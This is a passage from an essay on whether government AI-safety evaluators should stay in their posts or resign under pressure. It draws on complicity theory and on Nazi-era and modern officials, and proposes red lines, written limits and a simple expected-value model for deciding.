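| Knowledge and choice | May not know how the minister will use her results | Knows exactly which protection she is removing | May know only her briefing, but can ask what the tests found |
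| Contribution | Supplies facts, and perhaps credibility | Writes the text that ends the duty to report | Shapes what the public believes about the change |
| Shared purpose | Need not share it | Has to make the change work, but can try to narrow it | Has to argue for it, whatever she privately thinks |

The table leaves out how bad the main wrong is because that depends on the minister. If he says openly that the rule costs too much and that he accepts the extra risk, he may be mistaken, but he is making the kind of choice voters elect ministers to make. In that case there is little wrong for anyone to be complicit in, even the drafter, who does the most to bring about the result.

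Now suppose the minister claims that tests have found no dangerous models, when they have found several. A spokesperson who repeats the claim knowing it is false is deceiving the public herself, not just helping the minister do so. The drafter becomes more complicit if she puts the false claim into the official explanation of the rule. The evaluator is the least complicit as long as her reports are accurate, but she becomes more so if she lets the minister publish a misleading summary under her name.

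The drafter's case is the hardest to grade. Lepora and Goodin also consider how close an act is to the wrong and whether anyone can reverse it. Her words take legal effect directly, and undoing them may take years. But she might persuade the minister to keep the duty for the most powerful models, which would make the change less dangerous. Luban argues that someone in this position makes both a good contribution and a bad one, and that the good doesn't cancel the bad.

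Erica Newland, the Justice Department lawyer who regretted making Trump's orders easier to defend, put this more harshly. Luban quotes her fear that staying would have made her the kind of official who "pushed for carve-outs" in the Nazi race laws. She wrote in her *Response* to his article that she recognised the choice her colleagues had faced. Luban insists that today's populist governments are not morally equivalent to Hitler's. He compares only the form of the choice, and the difference between the wrongs matters a great deal under Lepora and Goodin's first test.

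### Arendt against the lesser evil

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany, believed that decent officials should leave a criminal regime and go home. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she attacked the defence that staying had been the lesser evil. According to Luban, Arendt thought that obedience in politics is support and that private disapproval doesn't count. She argued that the regime would have collapsed if all the Germans who later said they had been inwardly opposed had stayed at home at the start.

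She also thought that officials who stay lose their judgement. They tell themselves that they are accepting something bad to prevent something worse, but "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". Officials who calmly carry on working also reassure their colleagues, because people who are unsure whether something is wrong look to see whether anyone else is alarmed.

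Luban began his research inclined to agree with her. He uses the German term "desk perpetrator" for an official who sets wrongdoing in motion by drafting and signing papers, and coined "desk mitigator" for one who uses the same sort of post to soften bad policies. One person can be both, since softening a policy often means helping to carry it out. How much mitigators can achieve depends on their room for manoeuvre, which Luban calls *Spielraum*, an engineering term for the play between a machine's parts.

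He studied two government lawyers who stayed in their posts under the Nazis and softened some policies, and he decided that Arendt's advice was too simple. He found no sign that either man's principles had weakened in office. He suspects that acting on their principles helped the men keep them, because speaking up makes people rehearse their reasons and makes it embarrassing to back down later. Two unusual cases can show that officials can avoid moral decline, but not how often they do. Most officials can point to much less good than these two did, and Arendt may well be right about them.

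Arendt and Luban also disagree about what an official should assume her colleagues will do. Arendt imagined everyone leaving at once, which would have brought the regime down. Luban replies that very few people will leave, so each official has to decide what good she can do while most others stay. His assumption is more realistic for someone deciding alone. But if every official reasons this way, nobody starts a mass departure, even when it would work.

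Luban thinks that only continual efforts to do some good, or to prevent some definite harm, can justify staying under such a regime. An official also needs allies, or at least quiet sympathisers, to have any room to act. When an official has no such room, Luban agrees with Arendt that obedience is support and that it is time to leave.

Luban reasons that if officials could do good even under Hitler, officials in milder regimes should usually be able to as well. But he also gives a counterexample. A government tax lawyer told the Reagan administration that it would be illegal to let religious universities that discriminated by race keep their tax exemptions, and her superiors fired her at once. Officials in a democracy are much less likely to be killed for objecting, but they may still have no way to object from inside the government.

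*Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality Response*, a reply to Luban, criticises him for concentrating on individuals and neglecting the structure they work in. This matters for AI testing because an evaluator may do accurate work and behave blamelessly while a minister uses her unit's reports to avoid stricter rules.

### When an evaluator's service gives false assurance

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a career guide published before the 2026 midterm elections, recommends government work to people well suited to it. It also warns that they could do harm by suggesting, openly or by implication, "that the risks are being managed when they aren't". A respected expert can give this impression without saying anything false, because developers, journalists and legislators may see her name on a staff list and assume that somebody competent is in charge.

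Lepora and Goodin call a related problem complicity by consorting, in which keeping company with wrongdoers looks like approval. Luban notes that they count this as complicity only if it contributes to the wrong. An unknown evaluator adds little to a testing unit's public standing, while a famous researcher may add a lot. Williams thought George's choice would set no important example because George had no public role, but a well-known official can't rely on that excuse.

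An evaluator's service gives false assurance when her presence leads people to believe something untrue about safety. They might believe that her unit tests every powerful model before release, that its tests would catch the dangers that matter most, or that ministers act on its warnings. Any of these beliefs could lead a legislator to drop a bill or a hospital to buy a system it would otherwise have avoided. She can check by imagining how a well-informed legislator would react to learning exactly what her unit tests and what happens to its findings. If the legislator would be alarmed, the public is probably getting more reassurance than the work justifies.

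Evaluators can still give frank warnings inside government when their findings are secret, so secrecy alone does not make the assurance false. The position is worse if officials also ignore the findings, as they seem largely to have done in the 2026 decisions about Anthropic's models, and if the government or the developers mention the tests to calm critics. An evaluator who sees this should try to correct the impression before she considers resigning. She can ask that every report state which dangers the unit did not test for, refuse to appear in publicity, and answer legislators' questions accurately when the rules allow it.

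These measures may be enough. But if her superiors remove the stated limits from her reports and forbid her to explain them elsewhere, her skill and reputation will continue to support a claim she knows is false. 80,000 Hours advises people to be ready to change course when they find evidence that their work is doing harm, and this would be such evidence. She would still need to consider whether leaving would correct the public's impression, because a quiet resignation might not.

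### The case against resigning over complicity

Resigning can be self-regarding, because the official avoids complicity while other people live with the results. Although Williams defended integrity, he acknowledged that the villagers facing the firing squad "quite properly, have no interest" in Jim's integrity. According to Kathleen Clark, Susan Hennessey told experts in 2016 that staying at home to satisfy ideals of personal integrity would not make the world safer. An official who cares mainly about how later histories will portray her is no longer focused on the people she is meant to protect.

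An official's resignation may badly hurt the people who rely on her. An evaluator may be the only person in her unit who notices that a test misses a dangerous ability, or the only senior colleague willing to defend a junior one. If she leaves over a policy she could not have changed, they lose her help and the policy continues. They might reasonably object that she had no right to put her conscience ahead of their safety.

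Talk of complicity can also turn an ordinary disagreement into an accusation. Complicity requires a wrong, and a lawful policy isn't wrong just because an expert would have chosen differently. Careful thinkers disagree about how much testing AI needs. Excessive caution also harms people, and 80,000 Hours lists suppressing very beneficial technology among the ways officials could do harm. An official who treats weaker regulation as a moral crime may be claiming a certainty that nobody has, and calling the voters who chose it wrongdoers.

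Benjamin Wittes, whose advice Clark also reviews, thought government workers should not be tainted by policies they had no direct part in. Without a limit like this, a tax clerk would be complicit in a war, and no government could employ anyone who disagreed with it about anything important.

These are good reasons to stay under most lawful policies. An official can test her case by trying to describe the wrong without mentioning that she disagrees with the policy. "The minister is hiding a test result from hospitals that will rely on it" passes, while "the minister has cut the testing budget too far" probably does not. The charge of self-regard is also much weaker in the first case, because an evaluator who refuses to sign a false report protects the people who would have trusted it.

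### What an official can trade and what she cannot

An official can reasonably accept many of the drawbacks of staying for the sake of the good she does. They include embarrassment, the disapproval of friends outside government, and work on a lawful policy that she considers foolish. She can also accept lending the government some respectability if she can correct any false impression this creates. When the drawbacks are of this kind, it makes sense to ask how much good she is doing and who would replace her, and rough numbers may help her compare the options.

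Other acts are better treated as limits. An evaluator should not falsify a safety finding or knowingly help to misrepresent one, and no official should carry out a clearly unlawful order or help to inflict serious harm on innocent people. An evaluator who falsifies one report so that she can stay and write honest ones later has given up the main thing that made her worth keeping. Limits also guard against the forgetting that Arendt described. Someone who weighs each small deception separately can find a good reason for every one and stop noticing that they are deceptions.

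Weighing complicity against the good done by staying makes sense only if the official has some room to act. If she can't prevent or soften any harm, she has no mitigation to set against her part in it.

Jim's case shows that an extreme emergency might justify breaking even a rule against killing. The philosopher Avishai Margalit distinguishes bad compromises, which people may sometimes have to make, from "rotten" ones with radical evil, which they must refuse. As Luban notes, even Margalit would allow bargaining with Nazis to save people from death and humiliation. An AI evaluator is very unlikely to face such a choice. Jim knows exactly whom he will save and what he must do to save them, but a director who asks an evaluator to alter a result usually offers something much vaguer, such as more influence next time.

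## Officials who said they restrained authoritarian regimes from within

Many officials who served dictatorships later claimed they had stayed to limit the damage. Their cases are a hard test of the argument for staying, because the harm was so great and they had so few safe ways to object. The comparison is only about that argument and does not imply that any elected government is like a dictatorship.

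### Bernhard Lösener and the Nuremberg Laws

Bernhard Lösener was the German interior ministry's legal specialist on Jews from April 1933 to early 1943. He had joined the Nazi Party before Hitler took power. According to Oorlogsbronnen's *Bernhard Lösener*, a Dutch catalogue entry for a sworn statement he made, he helped draft 27 anti-Jewish decrees.

Late on 13 September 1935, Lösener's boss told him to fly to Nuremberg the next morning. Hitler wanted to announce new race laws at the party rally, and nobody had drafted them. According to Lösener's memoir, as retold by Luban, the drafters produced four versions in two days, and Hitler eventually chose the mildest. The Nuremberg Laws reduced German Jews to second-class status and banned marriage and sex between them and other Germans.

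The laws' reach then depended on who counted as a Jew. Some party radicals wanted to include anyone with a single Jewish great-grandparent. A decree that November generally required three Jewish grandparents, but it also included people who had two and practised Judaism themselves. Lösener spent years defending this definition, and claimed to have kept as many as 100,000 people of partly Jewish descent out of the laws' reach. He also said he had talked Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, out of deporting Jews with non-Jewish spouses, which he thought had saved 20,000 lives.

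Historians accept some of this. According to Oorlogsbronnen's *Legislating the Holocaust* (2001), Karl Schleunes, who edited the memoir, concluded that Lösener belonged to a more moderate group of Nazi racists and did ease the legal position of people with some Jewish ancestry. But nobody has found the four drafts, and officials had planned the laws well before that September. Lösener himself had attended a meeting in June 1934 on whether to make sex between Jews and other Germans a crime, and had opposed doing so.

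His memoir also leaves out a speech on race he gave in 1931. He had boasted that it persuaded most of his audience of 450 to join the party. The historian Cornelia Essner thinks the speech got him his job, though he attributed his appointment to chance.

Luban doubts Lösener's figures because he took them from race registers and census counts, which couldn't show who survived. Himmler may also have had his own reasons for sparing mixed marriages. Lösener described a series of battles over definitions but said little about what else he did during his ten years in the post.

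His worst compromise came after the mass murder of Jews had begun, when he drafted a letter for his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, recommending the sterilisation of all half-Jews. He later said that this was meant to save them from death, and that he and Stuckart had first made sure that sterilising so many people was technically impossible. If that is true, he was bluffing at the risk of other people's forced sterilisation, because he could not guarantee that the SS would not find a method.

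In December 1941 Lösener learned that Germans had massacred deported Jews near Riga, and he asked for a transfer. The transfer took 15 months, and he kept handling the most urgent business until then. He worried that people would associate his name with the killings, so he asked the ministry to publicise his move. In 1944 he sheltered someone wanted over the plot to kill Hitler, and the Gestapo imprisoned him for it.

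Lösener believed that the Nuremberg Laws had at least given Jews a fixed legal position. Luban thinks this was self-deception, because a state that writes racism into law prepares the public for something worse. Leora Bilsky and Natalie Davidson's *Response* faults Luban for neglecting the structure his two lawyers worked in, and Lösener's case strongly supports that criticism. A persecuting state needs definitions that thousands of clerks can apply, and Lösener was good at writing them. The three-grandparent rule protected some families, but officials also used it to determine exactly whom to persecute.

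### Helmuth James von Moltke in military intelligence

Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis from the start. He was an international lawyer who had helped Jews to emigrate, and he had studied at the Inner Temple and qualified as a barrister in London. One of his forebears had led the Prussian army to victory over Austria and France (Inner Temple, 2020), and the family name probably protected him for some years.

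In 1939 he joined the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, as a civilian adviser on international law. His job was to advise the armed forces on what the laws of war allowed, and he used it to argue against one order after another. He described these arguments in letters to his wife, Freya, often within a day. Luban draws on them for examples:

- In November 1939 he argued alone against 25 others over a measure of economic warfare. He lost the vote, got his chief's backing the next morning and won two days later.
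- In March 1940 he lost another vote, probably about the shooting of French prisoners, and asked to have his dissent recorded. An admiral took his side, and the following day an order from Hitler adopted his conclusion.
- In September 1941 he helped stop a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for each German soldier killed.
- In 1942 he shamed a reluctant superior into signing an objection to Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos. The order stood.

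Moltke lost often, and some of his victories were brief. In November 1941 he opposed 24 other officials over a decree from Lösener's ministry on German Jews. He delayed it, but the government issued it less than three weeks later. In 1943 he was pleased to have postponed forced labour for hundreds of thousands of people by ten days.

He was also organising the Kreisau Circle, a secret group that planned how to rebuild Germany after Hitler. The Gestapo arrested him for warning someone about an informer, about six months before the July 1944 plot, and discovered his other activities while investigating the plot. A Nazi court convicted him of treason, and the regime executed him on 23 January 1945.

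Luban finds that Moltke contributed nothing to German war crimes, but Moltke may have helped the war effort. The Abwehr supplied intelligence to the armed forces, and Moltke argued that obeying international law was good for the conduct of the war. He presumably chose this argument because generals would listen to it, but it may also have been true, since enemy soldiers are more likely to surrender to an army that treats prisoners decently.

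His presence in the service also misled people. The diarist Friedrich Reck, a conservative who hated Hitler and later died in Dachau, wrote in July 1944 that men like Moltke had provided cover for the regime's crimes for years. Reck almost certainly knew nothing of Moltke's legal work. But if such a bitter opponent took Moltke for a supporter of the regime, less hostile Germans could easily have done the same.

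Luban acknowledges that Lösener may have protected more people than Moltke. But their methods differed greatly, because Lösener wrote the rules for a crime, while Moltke's daily work was opposing crimes.

### Ernst von Weizsäcker and the judges' answer

Lösener testified about his ministry at the last of the American trials in Nuremberg, where Stuckart was one of 21 defendants. According to Harvard Law School's *NMT Case 11*, the trial lasted 17 months and had 339 witnesses. The first-named defendant was Ernst von Weizsäcker, who had been the foreign ministry's most senior official from 1938 to 1943.

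Weizsäcker said in his defence that he had stayed to prevent a war and, when it came, to help end it. Diplomats close to him had secretly warned the British about Hitler's plans. He also maintained that he could oppose the regime only by appearing to serve it, and that the papers he had initialled therefore didn't reflect his views.

The judges accepted some of this and acquitted Weizsäcker over the attack on Poland. But in March 1942 the SS had asked the foreign ministry whether it objected to deporting 6,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz, and he had initialled a reply that raised no objection. He said he had not known what Auschwitz was. The judges held that he should have objected, since the ministry had been asked and he knew enough about how the SS treated Jews.

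They also rejected the idea that good intentions could excuse his consent. In their view, an official may not agree to a murder now in the hope of helping to remove the chief murderer later, because the victims' deaths are certain and the benefit is not. His kindness to particular people also did not excuse a crime against thousands of strangers. One of the three judges dissented from the judgment.

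The court sentenced Weizsäcker to seven years, then dropped his one conviction for aggression and reduced the term to five. In *United States v Weizsaecker* (1949), the judges said they had given no weight to the prosecution's claim that he had not mentioned his "alleged resistance activities" before the trial. That was fair, because a man awaiting trial may have good reasons to keep quiet. He was convicted for what he had approved in 1942, and his resistance, even if it was all genuine, had done nothing for those 6,000 people.

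### Hans Calmeyer's decisions

Hans Calmeyer, a German lawyer in the occupied Netherlands, had a harder choice than Weizsäcker, who could have objected to the deportation without condemning anyone else. From 1941 Calmeyer ran an office in The Hague that ruled on doubtful cases of Jewish descent. People the occupiers had registered as Jews could apply to him with evidence that they had fewer Jewish grandparents than the register showed.

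Calmeyer accepted many applications that he must have known were false, including some supported by forged baptism records or sworn statements that a child's real father was a non-Jewish lover. Many estimates put the number of people he protected at around 3,000. Israel's Holocaust memorial, Yad Vashem, honoured him in 1992 as one of the Righteous Among the Nations, its title for non-Jews who risked their lives to save Jews.

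He also turned down many applicants, and the occupiers deported some of them to their deaths. When his home city of Osnabrück planned a museum about him, critics in the Netherlands and Germany objected to honouring a man who had decided which applicants would be exposed to deportation. His defenders reply that if he had approved everyone, the SS, which already suspected his office, would have closed it or reversed its decisions. Applicants also gained time while he considered their cases, and some used it to go into hiding.

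The defenders' argument is plausible for the office as a whole, but it can't justify every refusal. Nobody knows how many more applications he could have approved before the SS stepped in. The people he rejected were sacrificed without their consent to protect others, and they are entitled to ask whether he was too cautious. His record is still stronger than Lösener's in one respect, because he dealt with named individuals, and historians can trace what happened to many of them.

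### Russia's central bank since February 2022

Elvira Nabiullina, who has run Russia's central bank since 2013, faced a different version of the problem when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the bank's reserves. Within days she raised the main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, and the authorities restricted transfers of money abroad. The rouble recovered within about two months. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the economy would shrink by 8.5% that year, but it shrank by only 1 or 2%.

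Bloomberg reported in March 2022, citing unnamed sources, that Nabiullina had tried to resign and that President Vladimir Putin had refused to let her. The bank denied the report. She accepted a third term, which runs until 2027. Alexandra Prokopenko, an adviser at the bank, left after the invasion and now writes about the Russian economy from abroad.

Nabiullina's defenders can argue that a banking collapse would have hurt pensioners and ordinary savers, who had not ordered the invasion, long before it hurt the army. Critics argue that she has helped finance a war. A stable currency and working banks allow the government to collect taxes, sell its debt, and pay soldiers and arms manufacturers. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on her in September 2022.

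Both arguments are probably right about the effects. Lösener and Calmeyer protected people by making exceptions to a policy, but she protects savers by keeping the whole economy working, including the part that supplies the army. The usual argument that a replacement would be worse may therefore count against her. If a more compliant governor had printed money for the war, inflation would have hurt Russian households but also made the war harder to pay for.

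If she did try to resign and was stopped, she is less to blame for the first weeks of the war, when refusing Putin could have been dangerous. But that would not change what her work has done for the war since. Her high interest rates have annoyed the heads of some arms companies, but controlling inflation also preserves the value of the money the government spends on weapons.

### Telling restraint from excuse

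These cases suggest five things to check when an official claims to have restrained a regime.

| Official | Records made at the time | People or acts affected | Personal risk | Worst tasks | Help to the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lösener | Legal texts, but little on his motives | Large groups, in doubtful numbers | Some, greatest in 1944 | Drafted them | Workable rules for persecution |
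| Moltke | Frequent letters | Particular orders and prisoners | Execution | Opposed them | Slight, mainly through the Abwehr's war work |
| Weizsäcker | Some secret warnings abroad | Peace efforts that failed | Some | Approved a deportation | A working foreign ministry |
| Calmeyer | Case files | Named applicants | Considerable | Rejected some applicants | An orderly way to settle doubtful cases |
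| Nabiullina | None in public | Savers in general | Unclear | No public refusal | A steadier war economy |

Records made at the time are valuable because the writer doesn't yet know who will win. In 1939 Moltke had no reason to impress a postwar court, and his letters describe defeats as well as victories. A lack of records proves little, though, since keeping them could be fatal. Lösener said he burned letters in case the party searched his home, which is believable but impossible to check.

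An official's claim about particular people or orders is easier to check than a claim to have made things less bad. Weizsäcker could use his hope of ending the war to excuse almost any paper he initialled. Moltke's letter about the order of March 1940 gives a date and an outcome that historians can compare with other documents.

Taking personal risks is evidence that an official was sincere, but not that he did any good. Lösener put himself at risk when he sheltered a fugitive in 1944, but this did not undo the decrees he had drafted. An official can also take great risks and achieve nothing, as people who publicly object to a dictator often do.

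Refusing the worst tasks is perhaps the best evidence that an official kept some limit on what he would do. It is also when he is most tempted to use the usual excuse for staying, because refusing would probably lose him his post. Weizsäcker could have objected without refusing an order, since the SS had asked for his ministry's opinion and objecting was within his ordinary duties.

Officials are usually the wrong people to judge whether their work made the regime more effective, which is also the hardest thing to judge. Lösener seems to have sincerely thought of himself as an obstacle. It helps to ask what the regime wanted from an official and whether the regime got it. Hitler wanted race laws to announce at a rally and got them on time with Lösener's help, but he got little that he wanted from Moltke.

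### Whose accounts survive

Most claims of secret restraint come from people who survived and had something to lose. Lösener wrote his memoir in 1950. A journal published it in 1961, after his death, because supporters of his former colleague Hans Globke, by then chief of staff to the West German chancellor, wanted to defend Globke's record. Weizsäcker was on trial, and lawyers for him and his co-defendants submitted more than 4,800 exhibits, compared with about 3,200 from the prosecution.

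People the regime killed could not testify, and many had destroyed their papers. Moltke is an exception because his wife kept his letters and took them abroad after the war. Officials who tried to restrain the regime and failed had less reason to write about it, and those who resigned early had no dramatic stories about life inside a ministry.

After a regime falls, false claims of resistance can outnumber true ones. Suppose that ten of a regime's 100 senior officials restrained it, and that it killed five of them. After its fall, the five survivors say they resisted, and so do 30 officials who did not. Only one in seven of these claims is true, although each may sound convincing. Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, joked about how many people seemed to have been involved in the July plot.

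The example also shows why dismissing every such claim would be wrong, since half the people who really resisted are missing from the list. The cases here also cannot show how often staying works, because the many officials who quietly carried on left nothing comparable to study.

### What carries over to democracies

Under any government, an official who says she softened a policy should be able to point to a draft, a date or a person who benefited. Lösener's faith in definitions also shows how lawyers and technical experts can become so absorbed in winning a clause that they stop asking what the whole document is for.

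He thought an appeal to humanity would discredit him with Hitler, so he argued that a broad definition of Jews would turn too many German families against the regime. An AI evaluator might similarly defend safety testing to her superiors as a way to beat foreign competitors. She can do this honestly if she believes it. But if her superiors accept only that argument, they are likely to drop tests that don't help them compete.

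Much else about these cases does not apply to officials in an elected government. Moltke was resisting mass murder by a government that nobody could vote out, so his example does not justify secretly obstructing an elected government's lawful policy. Officials who serve a dictator's war can be seriously faulted for making his government more effective, but that is normally part of an official's job under an elected government.

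Officials in a democracy have less excuse for restraining a government in private, because they can usually take evidence of wrongdoing to a legislature or a court, and they can resign and explain why. Clark studied the letters and newspaper articles in which officials who left the first Trump administration gave their reasons. Former colleagues could contradict those accounts while memories were fresh, which nobody could safely do in Berlin in 1941.

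Even under Hitler, leaving a post was often less dangerous than officials later suggested. Lösener said that nobody in the civil service could leave the party without personal catastrophe, but Luban points out that he could have resigned his post without persecution, although he would have been out of work. Officials in democracies who say they had no choice usually face unemployment or something less serious. Losing a job can be a severe hardship for someone with a family to support, and it helps explain why she stayed, but it is not evidence that her staying helped anyone else.

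## Setting limits and comparing the two options

Bernhard Lösener had worked on anti-Jewish law for more than eight years before he asked for a transfer. An official in a democracy is very unlikely to face anything comparable, but the demands on her can also grow gradually. She can guard against this by deciding and writing down, before anyone asks, what she will refuse to do.

### Why limits come before the pressure

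Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model completed a cyberattack in three of ten attempts. Her director asks her to move the figure from the summary to an appendix. For the next report, he wants her to write "some attempts" instead of the number. A year later, he wants her to describe a similar result as "no reliable ability". Each time, he correctly tells her that the change from the last report is small, but she would have refused the final wording if he had asked for it at the start. If she had written down her limit before his first request, she could compare the new wording with what she originally thought acceptable, not just with last year's report.

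By then she has also spent two years earning the director's trust and has put up with work she disliked. Leaving would feel like wasting all that, although staying will not give her those years back either.

Luban warns that staying can inure officials to wrongdoing, and Erica Newland describes something similar in her *Response* to him. After two years of reviewing Trump's orders at the Justice Department, she found it hard to tell which fights were worth having, and her cynicism was "shading into numbness". An official in that state is badly placed to start working out her limits.

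Written limits can also stop an official from leaving too early. If she knows what would make her go, she is less likely to resign after one humiliating meeting. War on the Rocks' *A Moral Guide to Serving in the Trump Administration* reports that several commentators in 2016 thought experts should give the new president their best advice until he asked them to cross an ethical limit.

### Devices for keeping to a limit

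Eliot Cohen's undated resignation letter is the best-known way of setting a limit from 2016. Balloon Juice's *And so it begins…* reproduces the essay in which he advised appointees to keep a signed, undated letter in their office, as he had done in government. He also told them not to retract anything they had said about Trump. He thought even an arbitrary line was worth keeping, because people who cross one may never find their way back.

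Cohen's undated letter makes resigning quicker but does not ensure that an official will resign. According to Carnegie Council, General Milley drafted a resignation letter to Trump in June 2020 saying that he could not "stand idly by", but he stayed. He wrote it in response to events, and there is no sign that he had decided beforehand what would make him leave. An official could improve on Cohen's idea by attaching a list of the events that would make her date the letter.

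Clark found similar advice from other writers. Laura Rosenberger told career officials to write down the lines they would not cross and remind themselves of them every day. Richard Kohn, a military historian, advised people to think through how they would respond to a request that was illegal, immoral or "just plain stupid". He also suggested finding out how far they would have to defend the administration in public, which they can easily ask before accepting a post.

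Wittes wanted some appointees to get a promise from their superiors before taking the job. Trump had talked of targeting terrorists' families, so Wittes thought nobody should take a senior defence post without a clear understanding that there would be no war crimes. Such a promise could protect junior staff as well. But he thought Trump and his people would say anything, which makes their promises a poor safeguard. A promise is still useful, because if a director agrees in writing that reports will include every test result and later breaks the agreement, the evaluator knows that the terms of her job have changed.

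Most evaluators cannot demand promises from a president, but anyone can apply a test from Government Executive (2017) by asking whether they trust the head of their agency to refuse an improper demand. If they don't, the demand may be passed down to them, or they may take part in something improper and realise it too late. They should ask again whenever the leadership changes, as it did repeatedly at the AI testing centre in 2026.

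She also needs a date to review her decision. Wittes asked whether appointees were prepared to resign within three months, and three months is a reasonable time for a first review. The review has to include questions that could lead her to leave. Newland regularly asked herself whether to leave, but she compared herself with the replacement her politically appointed bosses would hire, and she kept deciding to stay. She now thinks she and her colleagues should have resigned early on.

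Newland suggests that officials also ask how much of their freedom to object they have left unused, and whether their competent work is giving the government more freedom to do harm. She had argued with her bosses and sometimes yelled at them, but when the attorney general gave her an award for her work on executive orders, she realised that she could have pushed much harder.

An outside confidant can help with these questions. Newland mostly talked to colleagues facing the same decision, while her superiors gave career advice that assumed employers would prefer people who had stayed. An evaluator could give a friend outside government a copy of her limits and her review date, without revealing any test results, and ask the friend to call her that day.

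Finally, the official needs savings, because she may not resign when her limit is reached if she can't afford to. Newland had no pension at stake and no family to support. She proposes that law schools offer "salary bridges" to lawyers who leave in the first year of such a government. The ABA Journal describes a lawyer, Chambers, who turned down the 2025 deferred resignation offer because she wanted to find another job first. That is sensible, but an official who waits for a job offer can't choose when she leaves unless she has saved enough to cover several months' living expenses.

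There is little evidence that these devices work. Demetre Daskalakis, one of the officials who left CDC in August 2025, said he had been ready to resign when he "hit the line", according to the Revolving Door Project. In 1942 Helmuth James von Moltke told his superior that he could not argue about an order to murder prisoners, because right and wrong did not depend on expediency. Luban records that the superior then signed the objection. But people who are already resolute may be more likely to set limits. A better test would compare officials who wrote their limits down with similar officials who did not.

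### Red lines for an AI evaluator

A red line works best when it describes an act that someone else could check. Daskalakis said that the firewall between science and ideology had completely broken down. That may well have been true, but people could argue for months about when it happened. An evaluator can set a more specific red line.

| Red line | Request that crosses it | Request that does not |
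|---|---|---|
| Altering a result | Leave out the attempts in which the model succeeded | Use another sound statistical method and say so |
| Signing an assurance she believes false | Certify that tests found no serious danger when they found one | Sign an accurate report attached to a policy she opposes |
| Concealing a serious danger from people legally entitled to know | Hide a finding from a congressional committee with a right to see it | Delay publication after the committee has received the finding |

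She should find out early, from a lawyer if necessary, who is legally entitled to which findings. The testing centre's 2026 pause in public reporting would not by itself breach any of these limits, because the public has no general right to every test result.

Erez Reuveni, the Justice Department lawyer who later took his complaints to Congress, refused to sign a false claim about Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had sent to El Salvador in violation of a court order. The New Yorker's *History's Judgment of Those Who Go Along* (2025) recounts that in April 2025 Reuveni told his supervisor he would not sign an appeal brief calling Abrego Garcia a terrorist. "I didn't sign up to lie," he said, according to his complaint. The department suspended him and then fired him.

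Reuveni refused without resigning. According to Clark, Luban similarly advised in 2016 that if an otherwise tolerable government ordered a human rights violation, officials must refuse to take part but would not necessarily have to resign. An evaluator should usually try refusing before she resigns, because the director may back down. If he publishes the false assurance under her name anyway, or she expects him to keep asking, she has good reason to resign.

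An official's red lines should not include policies she merely dislikes. Her superiors may test fewer models, concentrate on Chinese ones or move her unit closer to the White House. If she calls these red lines, she will either resign over a lawful choice or get used to ignoring her own limits. She is not overruling the voters by setting red lines, because they cover only her own actions and the government can still decide that a danger is acceptable and say so.

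An order to stop work can be harder to classify. Brookings' *When told to break the law must feds just follow orders* describes Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, who quit in January 2026 after she was told to stop investigating the immigration agent who killed Renée Good. Superiors normally decide which inquiries to pursue, but they can also end one because they fear the findings. An evaluator whose director halts a test should ask why and check that the partial results stay on file. An order to delete them would suggest that the director was concealing a danger.

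### A model of staying and leaving

If nobody has asked the official to cross a red line, she still has to decide whether staying does more good than leaving. In 2016 Lawfare published a question from an official who thought a replacement might be less likely to resist Trump's appointees, but wondered whether it would be worse to "lend him credibility by staying". A simple model can combine that worry with the chance that policy will change. The numbers below are invented. One unit of good might be one important safety test that would not otherwise happen.

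- *f* is what each year in post brings, meaning the good she does beyond what a replacement would do, minus the harm she does by lending the government her skill and reputation. Here it is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.
- *q* is the chance each year that policy turns in favour of her work.
- *G* is what her presence is worth when policy turns. Here it is 2, and the count then ends.
- *r* is the chance that she loses her post in a year when policy does not turn. Here it is 0.3.

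Let *V* be the total value of staying. She gets *f* this year, plus a chance *q* of getting *G*. There is a chance of (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) that policy does not turn and she keeps her post, in which case she starts the next year in the same position, again worth *V*. So:

*V* = *f* + *qG* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*V*

Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = (*f* + *qG*) / (1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose resigning has a 3% chance of winning a reform worth 10 units, for an expected value of 0.3, and her work outside government is worth another 0.5. Leaving is then worth 0.8. If *q* is 0.2, staying is worth (0.1 + 0.4) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), or about 1.14, so she should stay.

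| Assumptions | Value of staying | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.2, others as above | 1.14 | Staying |
| *q* = 0.05 | 0.60 | Leaving |
| *q* = 0.2, but *f* = −0.1 | 0.68 | Leaving |
| *q* = 0.2, but *G* = 1 | 0.68 | Leaving |
| *q* = 0.2, but *r* = 0.6 | 0.74 | Leaving |

Staying and resigning are equally good when *q* is about 0.097, so in this example she should stay if she thinks policy has at least a one in ten chance each year of turning. Most of the value of staying comes from that chance, not from her ordinary work. If *q* is 0.2, she should stay even if her ordinary work does slightly more harm than good, as long as *f* is above about −0.05. The chance of a turn is a respectable reason to stay, but it can also lead her into the effectiveness trap.

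### Estimating the chance that policy will turn

Nobody can measure *q* directly. The career guide *The US AI policy landscape* calls moments when action suddenly becomes possible "policy windows" and says they are hard to predict. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but took about six years to ban cigarette advertising on radio and television after the Surgeon General's 1964 report linked smoking to lung cancer.

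The administration's turn back towards AI testing in spring 2026 is some evidence that *q* was fairly high. Suppose that in early 2025 an evaluator thought *q* was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.05. The chance that the first turn would come in the administration's second year, as it did, is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, if *q* is 0.2, and 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 5%, if *q* is 0.05. She should now think there is about a 77% chance that *q* was 0.2.

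That still leaves a 23% chance that the lower figure was right and the people who stayed were lucky. A colleague who left in February 2025 because she put *q* at 0.05 may have made a reasonable estimate, even though policy did turn. Her estimate should have counted only policy turns that would make her presence valuable. In 2026 the government signed new testing agreements but gave the classified work to other agencies, so *G* may have been smaller than the evaluators who stayed hoped.

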